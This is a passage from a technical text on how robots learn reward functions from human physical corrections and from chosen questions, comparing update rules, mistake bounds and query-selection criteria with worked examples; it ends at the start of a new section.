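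$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,[\Phi(\xi_{\text{corrected}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the corrected path has more of some feature than the planned one, that feature's weight goes up.

Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from the noisy-rational model. They assume the person wants a high reward without moving the robot far from its plan, and the true weights are probably near the robot's starting weights. In the derivation, $\eta$ is the variance around the starting weights, so a designer who trusts those weights less should let each correction change them more. The robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights, which makes the update fast enough to run during the task. The designer must supply the list of features.

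Suppose the robot starts with a weight of $-1$ on time and $-2$ on closeness, and knows only the short and the long route. It sets off on the short one, with features $(10, 1)$. The overseer's true penalty for closeness is 10, and she pushes the arm onto a new path that takes 11 units of time with a closeness of 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, the update is

$$(-1,-2) + 0.5\,[(11,\,0.2)-(10,\,1)] = (-0.5,\,-2.4)$$

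The closeness weight has moved in the right direction, but the time weight has moved even more, although she had no complaint about speed. Avoiding the laptop takes longer, and the rule treats the extra time as something she wanted.

With only two features, this accident helps. The choice of route depends on the ratio of the weights, which has risen from 2 to 4.8, past the threshold of 4. The robot now takes the long route, which has a reward of $-7$ against $-7.4$ for the short one. But the accident does harm if there is a third feature, such as height above the table with a weight of $-3$. The robot used to accept 3 extra units of time to avoid one unit of height, and now it accepts 6. It will therefore make long detours that nobody asked for to keep the mug low.

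The same research group proposed a remedy for such *unintended learning* in 2018. As Losey and colleagues describe it, the robot assumes that each push is meant to change a single feature, picks the feature that changed most and updates only that weight. On the raw numbers above, the robot would pick the wrong feature, because time changed by 1 and closeness by only 0.8. The features must first be put on a common scale. Time in this kitchen ranges from 10 to 14 and closeness from 0 to 1, so time changed by a quarter of its range and closeness by four fifths. The robot then picks closeness, and the same step changes the weights to $(-1, -2.4)$. The time weight is unchanged, but the robot still prefers the short route, at $-12.4$ against $-14$. She would have to make five more such corrections before it switched.

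Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in simulation. Their simulated person wanted the coffee carried lower, but her pushes also tended to pull the cup towards her body. When the robot updated all weights at once, she had to correct it during 5.24 time steps on average, partly to undo what it had wrongly learned about its distance from her. When it updated one feature's weight at a time, she needed to do so during 3.56. If she pushed perfectly, the two rules did equally well.

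The results with 12 people and a real robot arm were more mixed. When two weights were wrong at the start, the one-feature rule learned a better reward function. When only one was wrong, it was better at leaving the correct weight alone but worse at fixing the incorrect one. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but it made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed.

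The benefit of learning from pushes at all was clearer in an earlier study with ten people, where a robot that updated its weights needed much less pushing than one that gave way and then returned to its plan. However, the researchers had chosen the intended reward themselves, shown every participant the desired motion and told them to correct the robot towards it. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn from people who already know what is wrong, but not how often they would have spotted the error on their own.

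### Limits on the number of mistakes

The best formal case for corrections is a set of theorems that bound how many mistakes a machine can make before it has learned enough. Amin and colleagues consider a person who has the same reward function across many tasks, such as her standards of considerate driving. Each task adds its own reward, such as one for parking the car, and the machine knows this added reward. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's regret is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, she does nothing. Otherwise, the machine has made a mistake, and she reveals how often the best policy would visit each state.

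The machine keeps a region of reward functions that could be hers and acts on the one at the centre. After a mistake, it can work out that her reward function lies on one side of a cut through the centre. It discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. Every cut shrinks the region's volume by at least a fixed factor, yet no cut removes the reward functions very close to hers. The mistakes therefore have to stop. If $d$ is the number of unknown weights, the number of mistakes $M$ satisfies

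$$M \le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

With 4 weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the machine makes at most 175 mistakes. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises the limit only to 267. But if the machine must learn a separate number for each of 90 states, the limit is about 95,000, which is another reason to use features.

The bound holds for any sequence of tasks, even one chosen by an adversary, who can force any algorithm to make on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. A machine that can design its own tasks needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ demonstrations, however many states there are.

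The theorem requires several things:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every unknown weight lies between $-1$ and 1.
- The machine knows how the environment responds to its actions.
- The person judges correctly whether the regret exceeds $\varepsilon$.
- Her answer is an optimal policy. If she can show only single trajectories, a similar bound holds with high probability, but it grows to the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms.

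Even when all of this holds, the theorem limits the number of mistakes but not their size, so a spilled drink and a scalded child count as one each. Regret below $\varepsilon$ can continue forever. The machine may also never learn the true reward function. If the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the person's first answer and make no further mistakes. Amin and colleagues also argue that a flaw the person fails to notice should not count as a mistake. That definition is reasonable for a theorem, but it excludes the errors an overseer would worry about most.

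Few people can answer with an optimal policy, but *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) uses answers that only have to be better than the machine's. In *coactive learning*, the machine offers the option that is best under its current weights, and the person returns a better one. The machine then adds the difference in features to its weights, which is almost the rule that Bajcsy and colleagues later used for pushes.

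Write $U$ for her true reward, $y$ for what the machine offered, $\bar y$ for what she returned and $y^*$ for the best option. Her feedback is *strictly α-informative* if

$$U(\bar y) - U(y) \ge \alpha\,[U(y^*) - U(y)]$$

for some $\alpha$ above 0 and at most 1. In the kitchen with three routes, an overseer with a penalty of 10 might move the robot from the short route, at $-20$, to the middle one, at $-16$. She has gained 4 of the 6 units that the long route would have gained, so $\alpha$ is 2/3. If her answer in round $t$ falls short of this standard, call the shortfall $s_t$. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret over $T$ rounds is at most

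$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt T}$$

where $R$ is the greatest possible length of a feature vector and $\lVert w^*\rVert$ is the length of the true weight vector. The proof assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of the features. The machine doesn't need to know $\alpha$, and no algorithm can improve on the rate of $1/\sqrt T$ in general.

For example, let both lengths be 1, so that the worst possible regret in one round is 2. If every correction captures at least half the possible gain, the average regret is at most 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. If corrections capture only a tenth of it, the bound is 2 after 100 rounds, which is no better than the worst case, and 0.2 after 10,000. Slight improvements are therefore enough, but the machine needs many more of them.

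Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the central assumption using records of 16 students who had each used Google to answer ten questions. They moved the results a student had clicked on to the top of the list, and independent assessors rated each result's relevance. The reordered list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. This held even though a third of the students had received their results in reverse order. But clicking on a link is far easier than steering a robot arm, so the study is weak evidence about physical corrections.

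If she misses an error, she returns exactly what the machine offered, so her gain is zero and her shortfall is $\alpha$ times the regret. The bound divides this shortfall by $\alpha$, so every missed error adds its full regret to the bound. The theorem remains true, but it doesn't limit the regret from errors that she doesn't correct.

### Five premises

The theorems assume most of what an overseer would want to know. To conclude that corrections will find and remove an error that matters, we need five premises:

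1. The robot shows the bad behaviour at a time when she can respond.
2. She notices it.
3. She can express a fix.
4. The learner credits the right feature.
5. The fix survives later training.

If all five conditions hold, the error goes away, and she spends no time on errors that never affect behaviour. The disagreement is about how often they all hold.

In the first kitchen, with its two routes, a robot that has learned a closeness penalty of 5 instead of 10 behaves just as the overseer wants, so she has nothing to correct until it moves to the second kitchen, where the error begins to matter. Correcting it there is good enough when the regret is 2, and the bound by Amin and colleagues supports this approach because it holds for tasks in any order. But if a robot carries hot coffee over a sleeping baby in one home out of a thousand, the first time anyone sees that behaviour may be the accident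 itself. The robot would have to show her the scene in simulation first, which means choosing that scene out of all the possible ones.

People may respond late even when they can see the behaviour. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who each supervised a robot arm as it tried 64 times to put blocks into matching holes. Some of its plans were designed to send it to the wrong hole or slightly to one side. Participants could take hold of the arm at any moment, and they believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would increase their pay. They made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 runs, but many participants waited until the arm had almost finished.

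Waiting did little harm in that task because the robot could still put the block in the right hole, whereas coffee can spill on a laptop halfway through the motion. The participants also had a single job, a visible goal and a reason to care, and we can't expect all of that of someone reading at the kitchen table. An earlier study by the same group also found that people sometimes made unnecessary corrections when the robot looked competent.

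A flaw the overseer doesn't notice can still add to regret, because regret depends on what she wants and not on what she sees. Amin and colleagues' view that a flaw nobody notices is not a mistake seems right for how gracefully the robot's arm moves, but coffee spilled into the keyboard is a loss whether or not she was watching. Some of her blind spots may also be systematic, in which case watching longer doesn't help.

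An overseer may also see that something is wrong without being able to show what would be right. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) had people use a handheld controller to nudge a humanoid robot while it stacked trays, inserted a marker into a groove and stacked cups. A model trained to copy the nudges succeeded in 11 of 36 trials, while the uncorrected robot succeeded in 12 of 36. On the trays, copying reduced the successes from 7 of 12 to 3 of 12. The samples are small, but Singh and colleagues give a plausible general reason. A correction suits the exact state in which the person made it, and an adjustment that looks sensible can still knock something else over.

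Coactive learning offers an answer, since her correction only has to be an improvement. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014) extends the approach to experts who can make only small, local changes, and includes algorithms that account for the effort these experts spend. But if the best route runs round the other side of the table and every slight push makes the present route worse, she can't lead the robot there one push at a time.

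Singh and colleagues used imperfect corrections in another way. Their robot learned from the nudges when to adjust its motion and which directions to try, then found the adjustments by trial and error. It succeeded in 27 of 36 trials. But the trial and error required a reward for succeeding at the task, which the researchers supplied. No such reward is available when the overseer's intended reward is still unknown.

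The push past the laptop showed that a learner can credit the wrong feature. The accidental parts of a push should roughly cancel out over many corrections if they are random, but not if they are biased, as when the simulated person kept pulling the cup towards herself. The robot can ask her what she meant. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about which feature mattered to ordinary comparisons, and its simulated learner needed fewer queries to learn the reward. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several corrections together, which helps when one push makes sense only in light of the next. None of this is enough if the feature she cares about is missing from the robot's list, because the robot will then attribute her push to something else.

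The fifth premise can fail even if the learner always interprets her corrections correctly. After the push past the laptop, the robot had weights of $(-0.5, -2.4)$ and took the long route. Suppose the table is empty the next day, and she hurries the robot from a path that takes 12 units of time to one that takes 10. The same rule changes the time weight to $-1.5$ and leaves the closeness weight alone. But the ratio of the closeness weight to the time weight has dropped from 4.8 to 1.6, so when the laptop is back on the table, the robot carries the coffee over it again. Updating one feature at a time would not prevent this, because the second correction was about time.

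Storing all corrections and fitting the weights to them together might not be enough here. Read as a comparison, the first correction shows only that the new path beats the short route, so $11 + 0.2p$ is less than $10 + p$ and the penalty $p$ is above 1.25, which is consistent with a penalty of 1.6. It would be safer to replay the laptop scene after every update and see which route the robot takes. Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the original policy frozen and adding an adjustment only in situations like those where people stepped in.

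An error can be likely to remain even when each of the five premises probably holds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the premises hold for some error with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is then about 0.21, so the error remains almost four times in five.

Repetition helps with every premise except the first. Once the robot shows the behaviour, the other four premises all hold with probability 0.35. If it shows the behaviour five times, and these are independent chances, the probability of at least one lasting fix rises to 0.89. Multiplying by the first premise's probability of 0.6 gives 0.53. For a disaster with only a 1% chance of appearing harmlessly beforehand, the overall probability can't exceed 1%, however attentive the overseer is. Corrections are therefore good for removing errors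 that are frequent and easy to see, but poor for finding rare and severe ones.

### What silence proves

Most of the time, an overseer says nothing. Amin and colleagues assume the robot can take her silence as satisfaction, since in their model she stays silent only if the regret is below $\varepsilon$. Shivaswamy and Joachims are more cautious, and note that a learner can leave out cases where the data contained no improvement, which happened when a student clicked on nothing or only on the top result.

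Silence can be strong evidence if she would have objected to an error. Suppose the robot takes the short route and considers penalties of 2 and 10 equally likely. If the penalty is 2, the short route is better, but she might still object 5% of the time. If she would object 90% of the time when the penalty is 10, her silence lowers the probability that the penalty is 10 from 0.5 to about 0.10. If she would object only 30% of the time, it lowers the probability to 0.42. If she has left the room, the probability stays at 0.5.

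Repeated silence can easily mislead the robot. After five silent runs, with a 30% chance of an objection each time, the formula gives a probability of 0.18 that the route is unsafe. This assumes that she had five independent chances to notice. If a cupboard door blocks her view of the laptop every time, the last four runs add no evidence that the route is safe, and the probability should stay above 0.4.

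The effort of making a correction also affects what the robot can infer when she makes none. Pushing the robot onto the new path gains her $0.8p - 1$ units of reward. If the effort of pushing is as bad for her as losing 3 units, pushing is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 5. A robot that knew this could infer from a push that the penalty is above 5, whereas the comparison alone shows only that it is above 1.25. But if she is watching and does nothing, the robot can conclude only that the penalty is probably below 5. It can't conclude that the short route is best, since that is false for any penalty above 4 and for some lower ones once the new path is available. Like the tolerance $\varepsilon$, her effort sets a level of regret below which she may leave the robot uncorrected every day.

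Her silence about one route is also little evidence of what she thinks of others. If the robot always takes the long route, she may never have a reason to say whether the laptop matters to her. Correction queries remove part of this ambiguity, since an answer of "no change" shows that she has at least considered the behaviour. She can still overlook the error, or approve a plan because changing it is too much work.

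### What the timing of a correction adds

If an overseer's silence means that she has found the behaviour acceptable so far, then when she intervenes should be informative too. Wang and colleagues tested this on their block-placing data. They trained a model to predict when a person would step in, and used it to infer from the time of a correction which hole the person had in mind. They combined this with where the person took hold of the arm and the direction of the first push.

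Timing improved the estimate for corrections that began in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the motion. With the latest corrections included, the combined model did worse than the model that ignored timing. Timing also added nothing once the robot had data on where the person let go of the arm, because she usually let go very close to the right hole. The main benefit of timing is therefore that the robot can start to help before she finishes her correction.

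The study also bears on how robots should interpret a lack of corrections. Much earlier work assumes that a person becomes exponentially more likely to intervene as the robot's behaviour gets worse. Wang and colleagues compared a model based only on how bad the behaviour was, measured in their task by path length, with one that also included how the motion looked, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the hole. The second model predicted interventions better. People seem to respond partly to whether the robot moves as they expect, so a smooth, direct motion towards a bad outcome might attract fewer corrections than its regret warrants.

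Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned corrections from the same data into two sets of comparisons. For the period after the intervention, they ranked the corrected motion above what the robot would have done. For the period before it, they ranked each moment below the one before, assuming that the behaviour had been getting steadily worse until the person stepped in. They used only corrections that began in the first 90% of the motion, which left 876. This suggests that about three quarters of all the corrections had begun in the last tenth.

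In the tests used to select the models, comparisons from after the intervention estimated the goal better than those from before it, with a mismatch of 0.07 against 0.16, where 0 is perfect. Comparisons from before the intervention better predicted when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. A model that combined the two sets did well at both tasks, including with people whose corrections it had not trained on.

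Wang and Fitzgerald also found that a neural network estimated the goal far better than a weighted sum of the same features, with a mismatch of 0.07 compared with 1.57. The update rule and coactive learning may have the same weakness, since both rely on weighted sums. But these features described the robot's motion, such as its direction and consistency, and a weighted sum of better features might be much more accurate.

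Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot, and they tested the forecasts only on runs that ended in a correction. The forecasts can help a robot predict when an intervention will come, but not whether a run without one was acceptable.

Singh and colleagues used timing to control a robot. They trained a switch to recognise the five time steps before each correction, so that the robot would adjust its motion only where a person would soon have stepped in. The switch turned on in all ten test runs without a person present. A switch trained on the corrections themselves never turned on, because by then the person had already changed the situation. For the marker task, the better switch still recognised only 17 of 36 held-out corrections. It was also trained to stay off at moments far from any correction, so if people had repeatedly overlooked the same error, it would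 have learned to stay off there too.

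## Choosing which question to ask

By asking the overseer questions, a robot can choose which situations to learn about, instead of learning only from corrections to the behaviour it happens to show. But the overseer may answer only twenty questions, so the robot needs a rule for choosing which to ask.

Bıyık and colleagues note in *Asking Easy Questions* that finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general. Most methods therefore work greedily, picking the query that scores best now, updating the robot's beliefs after the answer, and repeating. They differ in how they score queries.

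### One bit of information that is worth nothing

Suppose the robot in the first kitchen, where the long route takes 4 extra units of time, has narrowed the closeness penalty to 6 or 12, each with probability 1/2. In question A, the robot asks the overseer to compare the short route with an aimless detour that takes 19 units of time and avoids the laptop. If she never errs, she picks the short route when the penalty is 6 and the detour when it is 12, so the robot learns the penalty from her answer. But it takes the long route whatever she answers, because both penalties are greater than the 4 units of extra time.

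On another errand, a closed box blocks the robot's way. Going around it reduces the reward by 10. Pushing it aside loses nothing unless the box holds something fragile, in which case it reduces the reward by 100. The probability that the box holds something fragile is 0.05. In Question B, the robot asks her whether it does.

Entropy, $-\sum p\log_2 p$, measures uncertainty in bits. Question A removes 1 bit of it and question B only 0.29, because the robot was already fairly sure that the box was safe to push. Yet B is the useful question. Without it, pushing has an expected loss of 5, which is less than 10, so the robot pushes. If it asks first, it goes round only when the box is fragile, and its expected loss is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. Question B is therefore worth 4.5 and question A nothing. In general, if $J_w(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under weights $w$, a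 query $Q$ with answer $q$ is worth

$$V(Q) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[J_w(\pi)\mid q]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[J_w(\pi)]$$

which decision theorists call the expected value of information.

The same question can also be worth more when it removes less uncertainty, because its value is greatest when the decision is close. If the box were fragile with probability 1/2, question B would remove a full bit of uncertainty and be worth 5. At a probability of 0.1, it would remove only 0.47 bits but be worth 9, its maximum, because pushing and going round would then have the same expected loss.

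### Rules that count uncertainty about the weights

*Volume removal* picks the query whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the robot's belief about the weights. Its score is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(q\mid Q,w)] = 1 - \sum_q P(q)^2$$

where $P(q)$ is the robot's own forecast of the answer. With two possible answers, the score can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 whenever the robot considers both equally likely.

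That is a flaw, because an answer can be unpredictable for two reasons. The robot may not know what the overseer wants, or she may have no basis for choosing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query showing the same trajectory twice always gets the highest possible score. In the worked example from the opening section, with penalties of 2 and 10 equally likely and $\beta = 1$, comparing the short and long routes scores 0.493. Showing her the short route twice scores 0.5, although her answer would reveal nothing. Bıyık and colleagues say the rule had worked in practice only because the search for the best query tended to get stuck on other, more useful queries.

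*Information gain* separates the two kinds of unpredictability:

$$I(q;w\mid Q) = H(q\mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\,H(q\mid w,Q)$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the overseer's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights, and it comes from her hesitation. For the same comparison of routes, these are 0.99 and 0.28 bits, so the query gains 0.71 bits. For two identical routes, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. The rule therefore favours questions that the overseer can answer confidently but whose answers the robot can't predict.

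Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules with people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The same paper proposes a stopping rule in which the robot stops asking when no query's information gain exceeds its cost, such as the overseer's time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for maximizing information minus cost. But the cost has to be expressed in bits, and the value of a bit to the overseer varies. If every question costs half a bit, the robot will ask question A, which is useless, and stop before it asks about the box.

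### Rules that count regret

Regan and Boutilier start from what the robot would do with the answer. Their learner keeps a set $W$ of reward functions that fit everything the overseer has said, without assigning them probabilities. It follows the policy whose worst-case regret over that set is smallest:

$$\text{MMR}(W) = \min_\pi\,\max_{w\in W}\,\max_{\pi'}\,[J_w(\pi') - J_w(\pi)]$$

This quantity is the *minimax regret*. In the box example, pushing could be 90 worse than going round, while going round could be at most 10 worse than pushing. The robot therefore goes round, with a minimax regret of 10. Question B reduces that to 0 whatever the answer, and question A doesn't change it.

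In their experiments, the learner asks *bound queries*, such as "is the reward for this action in this state at least 5?". Since people struggle with numbers like these, Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing the query as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. After each answer, the learner knows a lower and an upper bound for every entry of the reward function. A simple strategy asks about the entry with the widest gap and splits it in half. Their own strategy also considers whether the entry affects the decision. It picks the state $s$ and action $a$ with the largest value of

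$$\max\{f(s,a),\,g(s,a)\}\;\Delta(s,a)$$

where $\Delta(s,a)$ is the gap, $f$ is how often the current minimax policy takes that action there, and $g$ is how often the policy that would embarrass it most does so. An entry that neither policy uses can't reduce the minimax regret, however uncertain it is.

On 20 random problems with 50 reward entries each, this strategy found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 queries. Proving that the policy was good took longer, with minimax regret reaching zero after just under 100 queries on average. A real robot can't observe its true regret, so it would have to keep asking queries until the minimax regret reached zero or fell to an acceptable level.

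Regan and Boutilier's strategy also left most of the reward function unknown. At the end, the gaps still added up to 67.8% of their original total, compared with 15.6% under the strategy that always halved the widest gap. Yet halving the widest gap gave worse policies along the way. In the two-server problem, where the reward function had 900 entries, Regan and Boutilier's strategy asked about only 12% of them, and regret was close to zero after 200 queries.

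However, because a minimax learner ignores probabilities, it can overvalue questions about unlikely possibilities. If the chance that the box is fragile were one in a million, the learner would still go round it every time and score question B at 10, although the answer would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of a unit. If a cautious designer includes every conceivable reward function in the set, the robot will therefore ask about everything.

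Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, bring the probabilities back. Their rule looks for two reward functions that are both plausible and would each make the other's best policy costly. Written with differences in reward (they use ratios of costs), it maximizes

$$P(w)\,P(w')\,\big[J_w(\pi_w) - J_w(\pi_{w'}) + J_{w'}(\pi_{w'}) - J_{w'}(\pi_w)\big]$$

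where $\pi_w$ is the best policy under $w$. The robot then shows the overseer the two policies' paths and asks which she prefers. For the box, the score is $0.05 \times 0.95 \times (90 + 10) = 4.75$. The penalties of 6 and 12 score zero because both lead to the same route.

Wilde and colleagues also propose measuring success by *path error*, the fraction by which the learned path's cost exceeds that of the best path under the true weights. Earlier work had mostly reported *weight error*, which depends on the angle between the learned and true weight vectors. In the first kitchen, where the true penalty is 10, learned penalties of 5 and 3.9 both look almost perfect by weight error, at 0.002 and 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their path errors are 0 and 0.43.

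The experiments compared the regret rule with information gain over ten queries. In a driving task with four features, information gain learned better weights, but the two rules had about the same path error. With more features, the regret rule did better. In a third task, a mobile robot crossed a building with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid. The regret rule found the best path in nearly every run after five queries, while information gain still had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight. Neither rule learned the weights well in that task.

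The regret questions were also easier to answer. In the four-feature driving task, the simulated user answered them correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% for questions chosen by information gain. Two paths that are each best under very different preferences usually differ enough to tell apart.

Wilde and colleagues tested which training error predicts performance in new situations. They drew thousands of estimated weight vectors and tested each one with the other car in a new starting position. Path error in training correlated at 0.92 with path error in the new scenes, while weight error correlated at only 0.28. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In the building, neither error predicted performance in new situations, because features there are local and learning about the areas between two doors gives a robot little information about the rest of the building.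 Low regret in training therefore suggests good performance on a new task only if that task draws on the same features.

### Questions for a robot that will work elsewhere

The overseer may answer questions in a simulator and then use the robot in a real home. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer say what the learned reward is for. The designer supplies a measure $f$ of how well two reward functions agree, and the rule picks the query that maximizes

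$$\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid q}\,[f(R_w,R_{w'})]$$

Ideally, $f$ would compare the learned reward with the true one. Nobody can observe the true reward, so the rule draws two reward functions from the robot's updated belief and treats one of them as the true one. Once all the plausible rewards agree under $f$, further questions gain nothing, even if the weights are still uncertain.

If $f$ is minus the regret from acting on one reward when the other is true, question B raises the expected agreement from $-4.75$ to 0 and question A leaves it unchanged. If $f$ measures whether two rewards rank every possible route the same way, question A is useful too, because penalties of 6 and 12 rank the aimless detour differently. Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the probability of the weights. That $f$ does not account for how the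 reward functions behave.

The table gives each rule's score for the two questions, assuming that the overseer never errs.

| Rule | Unit of the score | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | probability removed | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Information gain | bits | 1 | 0.29 |
| Minimax regret | fall in worst-case regret | 0 | 10 |
| Maximum regret between plausible rewards | regret, weighted by probability | 0 | 4.75 |
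| Expected alignment, with $f$ as minus regret | rise in expected agreement | 0 | 4.75 |
| Value of information | fall in expected loss | 0 | 4.5 |

All six would score question B at zero if the robot had ruled out a fragile box from the start.

Ellis and colleagues ran three tests of transfer. In an artificial test, 10 of the 15 trajectory features had a different distribution where the robot would be used than in training. In a simulated feeding task, the robot learned where to hold the spoon with one model of arm, then had to apply this to another. In a test with text, the learner asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, then had to judge comments from a forum on philosophy. Versions of the new rule beat information gain in all three.

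The comparison somewhat favors the new rule. The rule used examples from the target domain, which information gain can't use, and the researchers scored both methods on the kinds of measure that the new rule maximizes, not on the regret of a finished policy. Still, a designer who knows where the robot will work should use that knowledge, and the rule provides a way to do it.

Regan and Boutilier simulated an overseer who answers without error, while Wilde and colleagues and Ellis and colleagues simulated answers with the noisy-rational model. Their results show that the rules work if people answer as the simulations assume. Wilde and colleagues call for a study with users. Simulations also would not show whether a person finds the most decisive question upsetting or confusing, which might well happen.

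### The case for information gain

Information gain is still used despite the two-question example, partly because it is easier to compute than regret. It requires only the probability of each answer under a sample of possible weights, which takes about as much work as volume removal. Regret rules require the best policy for each candidate reward function, and finding even one of these can be a hard planning problem. Wilde and colleagues used 200 sampled weight vectors and the best paths they could find for them. Regan and Boutilier could compute exact minimax regret only for small problems, although an approximation that took less computation had an average error well under 10%.

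The other reason is that the designer may not know what the robot will have to do. Question A is worthless in the first kitchen, but in the second, where the long route takes 8 extra units of time, the best route depends on whether the penalty is 6 or 12. Without an answer, the robot takes the long route and loses 8 compared with a free passage. With an answer, it loses 6 if the penalty is 6 and 8 if the penalty is 12, an average of 7, so question A is worth 1 per trip. After five trips, it has been worth more than a question about a box that the robot meets once. Information gain doesn't favour one future task over another, which is an advantage if any of them could come up.

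In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested three rules a learner can use to choose the starting state for an expert's demonstration. The first picks the state whose demonstration gives the most information about the reward. The second picks the state whose demonstration gives the most information about regret, measured by whether each action in each state would be no better, slightly better or much better than the learner's current choice. The third does the same but weights each state by how often the learner's policy visits it.

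In a grid of 100 squares where the robot could start from only two of them, the weighted regret rule reached zero regret within 50 queries. The reward rule and the unweighted regret rule both lagged behind, so the improvement came from ignoring places where the robot would rarely go. In a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, the reward and regret rules did about equally well on both goals. These were small simulated worlds with 16 random instances each, but the pattern fits the argument that learning the reward and learning the right behaviour are nearly the same task when the robot could end up anywhere.

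Bajgar and colleagues also prove that the unweighted regret rule eventually produces a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its regret is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof shows that, until this happens, some query always yields at least a minimum amount of information, which cannot continue indefinitely because the initial uncertainty is finite. The resulting bound on the expected number of demonstrations is far too loose to use for planning. It exceeds a trillion for 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, $\beta = 4$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$.

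An unpredictable answer isn't always informative. One older rule has the robot ask for demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a grid with a "jail", a square that the robot can't leave and where all actions are equally bad. The expert acts randomly there, so the robot asked about the jail every time and learned nothing useful. With either information-gain rule, it learned an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

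Two 2026 papers extend information gain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* presents a way to sample plausible neural-network reward models, so that a learner can compute the gain without assuming that reward is a weighted sum of features. *Pragmatic Curiosity* combines information about outcomes and preferences with the expected value of the options, and tests the parts separately. Adding information to reward in this way requires someone to choose how much reward one bit is worth.

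Recent work also uses regret to compare rules for choosing questions. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers learners that ask language models instead of people to judge comparisons. It tests random choice, entropy and general reduction of uncertainty against rules that weight information by its relevance to the policy. One of these weighted rules also adjusts for the judges' biases. The main score is the regret of the resulting policy, but the study computes it from a reward model fitted to human answers, so the score is itself a proxy. Merker and colleagues instead choose comparisons that target underspecified features, those on which earlier teaching gave little evidence, and tested this approach with real participants.

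### Comparison, demonstration or correction

The robot can also choose what kind of answer to request. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, a system that chooses among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and verdicts of good or bad. It finds the most informative query of each kind, then compares those queries. It can compare them because, like the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, it treats every answer as a noisy-rational choice.

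When all types of query were treated as equally demanding, INQUIRE almost always used one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, the order that Bıyık and colleagues also favour. It used corrections only in a task where demonstrations were unavailable, with 14 to 18 corrections before it switched to comparisons.

The reason seems to be how the system interprets a correction. It takes a demonstration as evidence that the chosen trajectory is better than all the others it has sampled, but it takes a correction as evidence only that the new trajectory is better than the one it showed. A correction is then a comparison in which the overseer supplies the better trajectory, so a system that chooses questions by information gain will rarely request one if the overseer can demonstrate the task from the start.

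INQUIRE asked for more verdicts when it took the cost of each type of question into account. Callaghan sets the cost at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict, and divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost. The logarithm considerably reduces the differences, so a verdict has a quarter of a demonstration's cost but needs 54% of its information to be chosen over it. The theory doesn't determine these costs, and an overseer with a weak arm or little time would want different ones.

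Across the simulated tasks, INQUIRE learned better on average than learners restricted to one kind of query. Its advantage was clearest when every query had to start from the same state, where a second demonstration mostly repeats the first. INQUIRE can't choose the starting state. The method in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) chooses environments as well as the trajectories to compare.

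The simulated teacher in these tests answered every query as well as it could, and Callaghan points out that real people's mistakes would differ by type of query. A clumsy demonstration still shows roughly what the person wants, but a mistaken verdict gives the learner the opposite of what she means. In a separate part of the thesis comparing ways of representing the reward, people taught a related learner in person. Its performance and choice of queries were largely similar to those in simulation.

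### Asking permission for side effects

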